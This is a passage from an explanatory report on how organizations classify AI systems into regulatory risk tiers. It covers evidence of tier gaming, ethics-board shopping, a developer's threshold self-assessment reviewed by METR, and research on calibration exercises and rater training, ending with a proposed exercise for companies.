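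The audit is good evidence that the city missed likely violations. It doesn't establish why the employers failed to comply, so the 17 cases could include honest errors as well as evasion.

### US federal inventories

US federal agencies can downgrade an AI use that is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact by rebutting that presumption. The agency then avoids duties such as testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continued monitoring. Agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, and the inventory form has a separate answer for these cases, "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", so readers can distinguish them from uses that were never on the list.

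Counting these answers would be a starting point for finding bias but could not prove it. If an agency rebutted the presumption for 20 of its 50 listed uses, it might be avoiding duties, or the list might be too broad. For example, software that drafts maintenance summaries for a dam could resemble a listed purpose without controlling anything. Comparing similar tools at several agencies would be more informative, particularly if only one agency rebutted the presumption.

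Most claims that organizations game AI tiers are therefore still inferred from incentives. Under the rules, a provider could reword a system's purpose, a Canadian department could use the mitigation discount, and a US agency could rebut a presumption. New York has documented cases of likely non-compliance, but no evidence of what the employers intended.

### Choosing a lenient ethics board

Research sponsors can sometimes choose which ethics board reviews a study. *Human Subjects Research* (US Government Accountability Office, 2009) describes an undercover test in which investigators invented a medical device company and a gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens after an operation. They sent the dangerous protocol to three commercial boards. Two rejected it, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it.

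The investigators also advertised an ethics board that did not exist, and a real research company approached it about a trial. The test documents weaknesses in the system, including one board's failure to stop a dangerous study. It covered only three boards and one protocol, so it can't show how common such failures were. It also doesn't show that real sponsors submitted a study to one board after another until one approved it.

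In 2002 the Food and Drug Administration considered a rule against this practice, known as "IRB shopping", that would have required sponsors to tell a new board about earlier reviews. It dropped the idea in 2006, after commenters said that shopping was rare. But without a duty to disclose earlier reviews, there is little data on how rare it is. A second submission can be legitimate if the sponsor has improved the protocol or wants a faster board.

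In *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (2006), Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott objected to for-profit ethics boards because they depend on fees from the companies whose studies they judge, and those companies can take their business elsewhere. Ezekiel Emanuel replied that university boards also have financial conflicts, because their institutions profit from research, and that there was no good evidence that commercial boards did worse.

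Companies that can choose their reviewers can turn random disagreement into bias. In the model of random error described earlier, a reviewer has a 16% chance of rating a system too low if its true risk is one standard deviation of the reviewer's error above the line. If a company asks five independent advisers about that system and keeps the lowest answer, the chance of too low a tier rises to 58%, even if none of the five is dishonest or biased. The same could happen if an employee keeps asking a language model to reconsider and saves only the answer they like. Requiring companies to keep every opinion they obtain would make such selection easier to detect.

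### An outside check of a developer's own judgment

AI developers also judge for themselves whether their models have crossed the thresholds in their safety policies. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier pace and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in that version and called a figure above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Brinsa adds that METR considered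 "roughly two" a more informative description than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic thus described a borderline result publicly in the more favourable way. This isn't evidence of deliberate evasion, since the company gave METR the private version and thought its own estimate more likely too high than too low. Outsiders can only partly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, thought the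 company seemed to have crossed it already.

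## Calibration exercises and what they achieve

In a calibration exercise, several people classify the same cases separately, then compare their answers and discuss the differences, so that they will classify later cases more consistently. Research ethics committees in England have done something close to this for years, but nobody has shown that it made them more consistent. In controlled studies from other fields, training sometimes raised agreement a lot and sometimes not at all, and accuracy did not always rise with agreement. No one seems to have published an exercise of this kind on AI risk tiers yet.

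### Shared Ethical Debate

The Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 ethics committees in England, runs exercises called Shared Ethical Debate a few times a year. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes the procedure. The Authority picks a real application that has already been through ethics review and gets the researchers' permission to reuse it. About twenty committees discuss the application and decide whether they would approve it. Each committee sends its minutes to a coordinator, who compares the decisions and the concerns behind them. The Authority then tells the committees how they compared and uses the results to plan training and guidance.

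Trace and Kolstoe don't describe a joint meeting where committees settle their differences, or a second application to test whether they have converged. The exercises therefore measure disagreement better than they reduce it.

The table shows the two exercises that Trace and Kolstoe analysed, along with a separate test in which the committees did not know which application was being compared.

| Exercise | Subject of the application | Decisions | Pairs that agree |
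|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise 19 | Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
| Exercise 20 | Boxes for babies who sleep beside their parents | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |
| Undisclosed test | Feeding premature babies during blood transfusions | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% |

The 49% in exercise 19 is no better than chance, since there were only two outcomes. Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why some committees rejected the herbal medicine study and others only asked for changes.

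Committees in a Shared Ethical Debate know that the application is a test. Some may have responded by raising more concerns than usual, while others had surprisingly little to say, perhaps because they wanted to get on to the real applications. They also can't question the researchers, who might have answered some of their concerns.

### The undisclosed test of twelve committees

*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* describes how Gale, Hyde and Modi avoided both problems. The Authority asked 88 committees whether they would review an application that other committees would also receive, but did not tell them which one it would be. Twenty-seven agreed, and the researchers used twelve. Four committee coordinators noticed the duplicate application, so the Authority told them about the test and asked them to keep it from their members. The researchers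 attended six of the meetings, answered questions by telephone at four others and replied to the committees' letters.

After the first round, one committee had rejected the application and eleven had asked for a written response, so 83% of pairs of committees agreed. After the correspondence, nine of the eleven approved the trial and two rejected it, and agreement fell to 59%. (Trace and Kolstoe count one of the eleven as an immediate approval, which would make the first figure 68%, but the final totals are the same.) Because most committees had first asked for a response, the earlier figure did not show that they disagreed about whether researchers could enrol babies unless their parents opted out.

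A calibration exercise on AI systems could hide disagreement if it let people answer "needs more information". Two classifiers could both choose that answer and then pick different tiers once they had the information. The organizer should supply the missing facts and ask for a final tier.

Correspondence also resolved some disagreements. One committee had thought the opt-out arrangement unethical but accepted it after the researchers sent more evidence. Because Shared Ethical Debate stops before this stage, its decisions may differ from those the same committees would finally reach.

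### The consistency score

Trace and Kolstoe also measured whether committees raised the same concerns. They sorted the comments in the minutes into themes, such as data protection or the wording of an information sheet, and called a theme a "top theme" if more than half the committees in that exercise mentioned it. Each committee's score is:

consistency score = top themes the committee raised / all themes the committee raised

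A committee that mentioned only top themes would score 1, and one that mentioned none would score 0. The average was 0.23 in exercise 19, 0.35 in exercise 20 and 0.32 in the undisclosed test. Most of what a typical committee discussed was therefore not a concern for most of the others. Only one of the 47 committees scored above 0.5.

The score favours committees that raise few themes. In exercise 20, one committee raised 13 of the 14 top themes and 30 others, so it scored 13/43, or 0.30. Another raised only seven top themes and nine others, and scored 7/16, or 0.44. The first committee appears less consistent even though it covered nearly everything its colleagues thought important.

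The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the comments. If "problems with the consent form" were split into five narrower themes, fewer would reach a majority and the scores would fall, even though the committees' comments were the same. Trace and Kolstoe did not separate positive comments from negative ones, so a committee that praised a recruitment method and one that condemned it would count as sharing a theme. The score also depends on the minutes, which varied in quality.

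Exercise 19 had significantly lower scores than the other two, probably because it dealt with herbal medicine, a contentious subject. Trace and Kolstoe therefore think it is more useful to compare committees within an exercise than between exercises. A committee that scores far below the others might need training, but a rise in the average from one exercise to the next could just mean that the second application was easier.

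### Whether committees became more consistent

In *Reviewing code consistency is important* (2018), Trace and Kolstoe looked back on more than 20 exercises and wrote that committees' decisions had broadly become more consistent, while the reasons in the minutes still varied widely. They gave no figures for the trend.

Even if decisions did converge, the exercises may not be the reason. There was no control group of committees that did the same work without taking part. The Authority had also introduced other guidance, including templates for reviews and minutes, any of which could have had an effect. The exercises used different applications, and Trace and Kolstoe acknowledge that the Authority did not always run the exercises in the same way.

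In Angell and colleagues' study of 2004–05, 76% of pairs of committees made the same first decision, compared with 49% and 61% in exercises 19 and 20 about a decade later. These figures can't show whether committees became more or less consistent, because the committees were judging different studies.

The committees may not have used the Authority's guidance in their discussions. According to all the reports on exercises 14 to 18, committees did not explicitly refer to the guidance, although it covered the topics they were discussing. Members could have followed it without citing it, but the minutes contain no evidence that they did.

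### The Australian exercise

Australian researchers have since borrowed the method. *HREC Decision-Making and Data Sharing in Clinical Research*, which McWhirter, Eckstein and Warren presented at a conference in December 2025, describes an exercise with a mock application to reuse individual participants' data from a 2018 clinical trial of oxygen levels for very premature babies. The applicants wanted to study the parents' quality of life. In one version, the families had given broad consent to future research, while in the other, the original consent form did not mention future research.

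The researchers invited 188 ethics boards. Thirty-four volunteered, but only 18 returned a record of their deliberations.

| Version | Approved | Required revisions | Rejected | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad consent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| No mention of future use | 0 | 10 | 2 | 70% |

The six boards split evenly across three outcomes on the first version, which is the most they could have disagreed because an even split gives the fewest matching pairs. Broad consent raises the question of whether the new study falls within what the families agreed to, so it may not make the decision easier. With only six boards, the split could also be partly chance. Fewer than one in ten of the invited boards completed the exercise, and those that did may not be typical.

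The records show where the boards disagreed. McWhirter and Eckstein's *Data Sharing for Secondary Research in Australia* quotes one board that considered the data de-identified and therefore outside the Privacy Act, and another that thought removing names and addresses might not be enough. Some boards found a waiver of consent well justified, while others saw no valid reason for one. One board said it did not approve any access by people outside the original department.

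McWhirter and Eckstein recommend education on de-identification, examples of acceptable waivers and opportunities for boards to agree on key criteria. These recommendations are sensible given the results, but the exercise did not test whether they work. To test that, the boards would have to review a comparable new application after receiving the guidance.

### Controlled studies of training

Researchers in other fields have compared trained and untrained people. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or not watch an 11-minute video about scoring grant proposals. The video explained the nine-point scale of the US National Institutes of Health, worked through examples and stressed that small differences in scores affect who gets funded.

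The professors then assigned scores to four short descriptions, such as a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness. Those who had watched the video chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. Their agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation (on which 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.89, compared with 0.61 for the others. Experienced reviewers benefited as much as novices, even though they had said they knew the scale well.

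However, the professors read descriptions copied word for word from the scale's definitions rather than actual proposals, so the test measured whether they knew what each number meant. Sattler and colleagues say their results are probably a best case. The equivalent for AI would be to ask people which tier covers safety components, but not whether the software in a particular gas burner is one.

A study of medical trials more closely resembled assigning tiers. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) had four doctoral students with no experience of this work rate the "risk of bias" in published trials, meaning the chance that flaws in a trial's design had distorted its results. The students rated each of six possible flaws as low, unclear or high risk. All four first heard the same one-hour lecture. Two, chosen at random, also received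 written decision rules, practised on ten articles and discussed their answers with an experienced rater. Their training took about eight hours. Both pairs then rated 56 trials that none of them had practised on.

| Weighted kappa across the six flaws | Lecture only | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two students in a pair | 0 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Between the pair's agreed answer and the experts | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

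The trained students agreed with each other almost perfectly, but their agreement with the experts improved much less. It was higher than the other pair's for all six flaws, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. When judging whether the people who measured a trial's results knew which patients had received the treatment, the trained students always agreed with each other (a kappa of 1.00), but their kappa with the experts was only 0.41.

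With two students in each group, one unusually careful or careless person could account for much of the difference. The experts had also used the same written rules, and one of them had trained the students, so "accuracy" partly means agreement with the teacher. The study is still encouraging because the training carried over to new cases, which few other studies have tested.

The students who had heard only the lecture discussed their differences and settled on joint answers, but da Costa and colleagues did not think these would agree well enough with another research group's. Two companies that rely on internal discussion could likewise each reach a consensus and still put the same product in different tiers.

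### Frame-of-reference training

Employers have long used similar methods to train managers who rate staff. In frame-of-reference training, people learn what good and bad performance look like on each criterion, practise on examples and compare their ratings with a reference answer. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined many studies and concluded that the training improves accuracy. *Frame of reference rater training issues* found that it could still improve accuracy when people gave their ratings two weeks later.

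Part of the benefit may come from practice. *Rater training*, which used a stricter control group than earlier studies, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and more so when raters received feedback. Explaining the rating standards made raters agree more but did not improve accuracy beyond what practice and feedback achieved. For AI tiers, judging practice cases and seeing the answers might therefore be more useful than a lecture on the law.

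### Null results

A study of Norwegian grant reviewers shows why a control group matters. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 42 reviewers into two groups. One group received reports comparing each reviewer's own scores with the committee's, and the other received only general information about the committee's scores. Between 2017 and 2018, the average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points on a ten-point scale in the first group and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the second. The difference between these changes was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that personal reports improved agreement more than general information did.

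Agreement on whether a proposal was eligible for funding rose only in the group that received general information, from 86% to 93%. Hesselberg and colleagues could not explain this and suspect it was a quirk of the data. Of the 18 reviewers who answered a survey about the personal reports, 17 wanted to receive them again. As with the Delft decision tree, the reports' popularity did not indicate how well they worked.

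Reviewers learned from the personal reports that they were stricter or more lenient than others, but not how to interpret the criteria. Shared Ethical Debate may have the same limitation if committees receive a summary of the results but never discuss the reasons together.

Longer training does not always help either. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people who mark medical students' practical exams and found inconsistent effects. In a 1980 study by Newble and colleagues, 18 examiners scored videos, and some of them then had half an hour of training, either alone or followed by two hours of group discussion. When they scored the same videos two months later, the training had not significantly improved their agreement. In other studies, examiners mainly became stricter. Where training did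 help, the benefit was clearest in marking borderline students, which is promising for classifying AI systems close to the line between two tiers.

There are similar disappointments elsewhere:

- In *Pharyngeal Residues Scoring through the Yale Pharyngeal Residue Severity Rating Scale (YPRSRS)*, training clinicians to rate how much food remains in a patient's throat made no significant difference to their agreement.
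- *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes a trial with 44 surgeons in which the accuracy of those who had intensive training was 88%, against 80% after a shorter course. The difference was not significant, though the trial may have been too small to detect one.
- *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* found that intensive training may have brought psychiatrists' ratings closer together but did not make them more reliable. Ratings can move closer together without people getting better at telling cases apart, for example if everyone starts to avoid extreme scores.

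Gains can also fade. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which a self-taught course helped reviewers find more errors in manuscripts, but the improvement did not seem to last.

### Researchers who judged their own studies

Most of these studies involved people with nothing to gain from a particular rating. Researchers in a US pilot were in a position closer to that of AI providers, because they used an online questionnaire to decide whether their own studies were exempt from ethics review. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* reports that the pilot covered 542 studies at ten universities from 2014 to 2017. Each university's ethics board independently reviewed the same studies.

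The questionnaire fully processed only 264 of the cases. It flagged many of the others because they involved children, prisoners or other possible complications, or because the researchers seemed unsure what counted as "research" or "human subjects". Its result matched the board's decision in 81% of the 264 cases. This figure leaves out many of the harder cases, on which agreement would probably have been lower.

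The Association for Psychological Science says the true rate might be as high as 94%. Reaching that figure means excusing at least ten mismatches in which a university applied stricter rules than the federal ones, and up to 23 in which researchers misunderstood the exemption categories. Excusing the first group is reasonable if the aim is to test how well people apply the federal rules, but excusing the second is not, because misunderstanding the categories is one of the main ways people misclassify their own work. Excusing only the ten would give about 85%.

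The researchers also had little reason to slant their answers, since the ethics board was going to review the study anyway. They might have answered differently if a favourable result had spared them the review. The pilot is therefore better evidence of whether people can classify their own work than of whether they will do so honestly.

The organizers used the mismatches to improve the questionnaire. They found that it had not properly screened studies that collected sensitive information, such as drug use, together with people's identities. The revised version refers such studies to the board, starts with the questions that rule a study out, and explains the confusing terms with contrasting examples. A company could improve its AI questionnaire in the same way.

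### Exercises on AI systems

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies of AI classification described earlier is a complete calibration exercise. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues compared five experts' readings of two systems, but the experts did not then discuss their readings and judge new systems. In the Siemens study *Self-Service or Not?*, participants did not all classify the same systems. The raters in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* practised together until they agreed well, but they were sorting legal duties, and no untrained group did the same task for comparison.

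Calibrating people on AI risk tiers is therefore reasonable, though the evidence for it is indirect. It seems most likely to help when classifiers practise on realistic cases and learn why their answers differed. Giving them only statistics about their own strictness seems least likely to help.

### How an organization could run one

Suppose a company has an inventory of 300 AI systems and six people who classify them. It could run an exercise as follows:

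1. The organizer chooses 40 systems, some clear and some boundary cases, and randomly divides each kind between two sets of 20.
2. The organizer writes a description of each system that covers its intended purpose, inputs, outputs, users and human oversight.
3. The six classifiers rate the first set alone and write down the facts and the provision that decided each answer.
4. The organizer calculates how well they agreed on each tier.
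5. The classifiers discuss the systems on which they differed, and the organizer records the outcome and the reasons.
6. The classifiers rate the second set alone.

At 15 minutes per system, each set would take a person five hours.

The clear cases test accuracy. Without them, the group might converge on the wrong tier, as the students trained by da Costa and colleagues sometimes converged on an answer the experts had not given. The organizer could base the clear cases on examples in the European Commission's guidelines, changing the details so that people can't look up the answer. Good boundary cases include systems that staff have argued about and those for which the company claimed the Article 6(3) exemption. Both sets should include high-risk systems, and the organizer should ask separately about the high-risk duties and the transparency duties.

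### Agreement by tier

An overall agreement figure can hide disagreement about the high-risk tier. Suppose the six classifiers unanimously call 12 of the 20 systems not high-risk and two high-risk, but split three against three on the other six. Six classifiers form 15 pairs. All 15 pairs agree on each of the 14 unanimous systems, and six pairs agree on each split system, so overall agreement is (14 × 15 + 6 × 6) / 300, or 82%.

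To find the agreement for one tier, the organizer takes every rating that used it and counts how many of the other five classifiers chose the same tier for that system. Of the 30 high-risk ratings, 12 are on the unanimous systems, where all five other classifiers agree, and 18 are on the split ones, where only two do. Agreement on the high-risk tier is (12 × 5 + 18 × 2) / (30 × 5), or 64%. For "not high-risk" it is 88%. When one of these classifiers calls a system high-risk, there is about a one-in-three chance that another given classifier would not.

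The organizer should publish the answer counts alongside any kappa or alpha. When the five experts in Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues' study checked the facts that TERE4AI had extracted, 62 of their 72 answers were "yes", yet alpha was −0.03 because the answers were so heavily skewed toward "yes".

### Recording reasons as precedents

The discussion should establish whether people disagreed about the facts or about the rule. If facts were missing, the company needs better descriptions of its products. If a term in the rule was unclear, the company needs an agreed interpretation or advice from a regulator. A vote would settle the tier of one product, but the same dispute would recur with the next one.

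Classifiers should explain their answers even when they agree. Suppose two people call a shift-planning tool high-risk, one because it ranks workers by punctuality and the other because it changes their regular hours. They will probably disagree about a tool that changes hours without using personal traits. English ethics committees may have the same problem, since Trace and Kolstoe found that they reached similar decisions for very different reasons. Thampy and colleagues note that calibration studies often leave it unclear whether the goal is matching scores or shared reasoning.

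A useful precedent would state the tier, the facts that decided it, the provision the group applied and any change that would alter the tier. It should also include the strongest objection, so that people classifying later systems can tell whether the case was close. The Siemens tool had a free-text field for explaining answers, which users valued when they were unsure. A company would have to review its precedents when the law changes, as it did for machinery in 2026, or when a regulator publishes a conflicting example.

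### Why the retest needs new cases

If the classifiers rated the first 20 systems again, they could agree on all of them just by remembering what the group had decided, so their agreement would not show that they could apply the reasoning to a new system.

Agreement can also rise on a retest when nobody has learned anything. Suppose two people judge 40 systems that are exactly on the line between two tiers, and each person is equally likely to choose either tier. They will disagree on about 20. If the organizer retests only those 20, and their answers are just as random the second time, they will disagree on about ten. A discussion held between the two tests would appear to have halved their disagreement. Real people's answers are more stable, so the effect would usually be smaller, but retesting only the cases people disagreed on still tends to exaggerate the improvement.

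A second set of new cases may happen to be easier than the first. The company can deal with this by having three classifiers start with set A and the other three with set B. Each group discusses only its first set, then rates the other. For each set, the organizer can compare agreement in the group that rated it before a discussion with agreement in the group that rated it after one. To separate the effect of discussion from that of practice, other classifiers would have to rate both sets without discussing either.

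A small exercise can reveal unclear terms, but it can't measure improvement precisely. With two classifiers, each round would need about 80 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 60% to 80%. More classifiers would reduce that number, though not in proportion, because they would all be judging the same systems. Companies could pool their results and exchange some cases, which would also show whether they agree with each other. Another test several months later would show whether any gain had lasted.

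People may classify more strictly in an exercise than in their normal work, where a high-risk label can delay a product and cost money. To check for this, the company could put a few disguised test cases through its ordinary approval process, as Gale, Hyde and Modi did with the ethics committees, or have outsiders re-rate some of its live systems.
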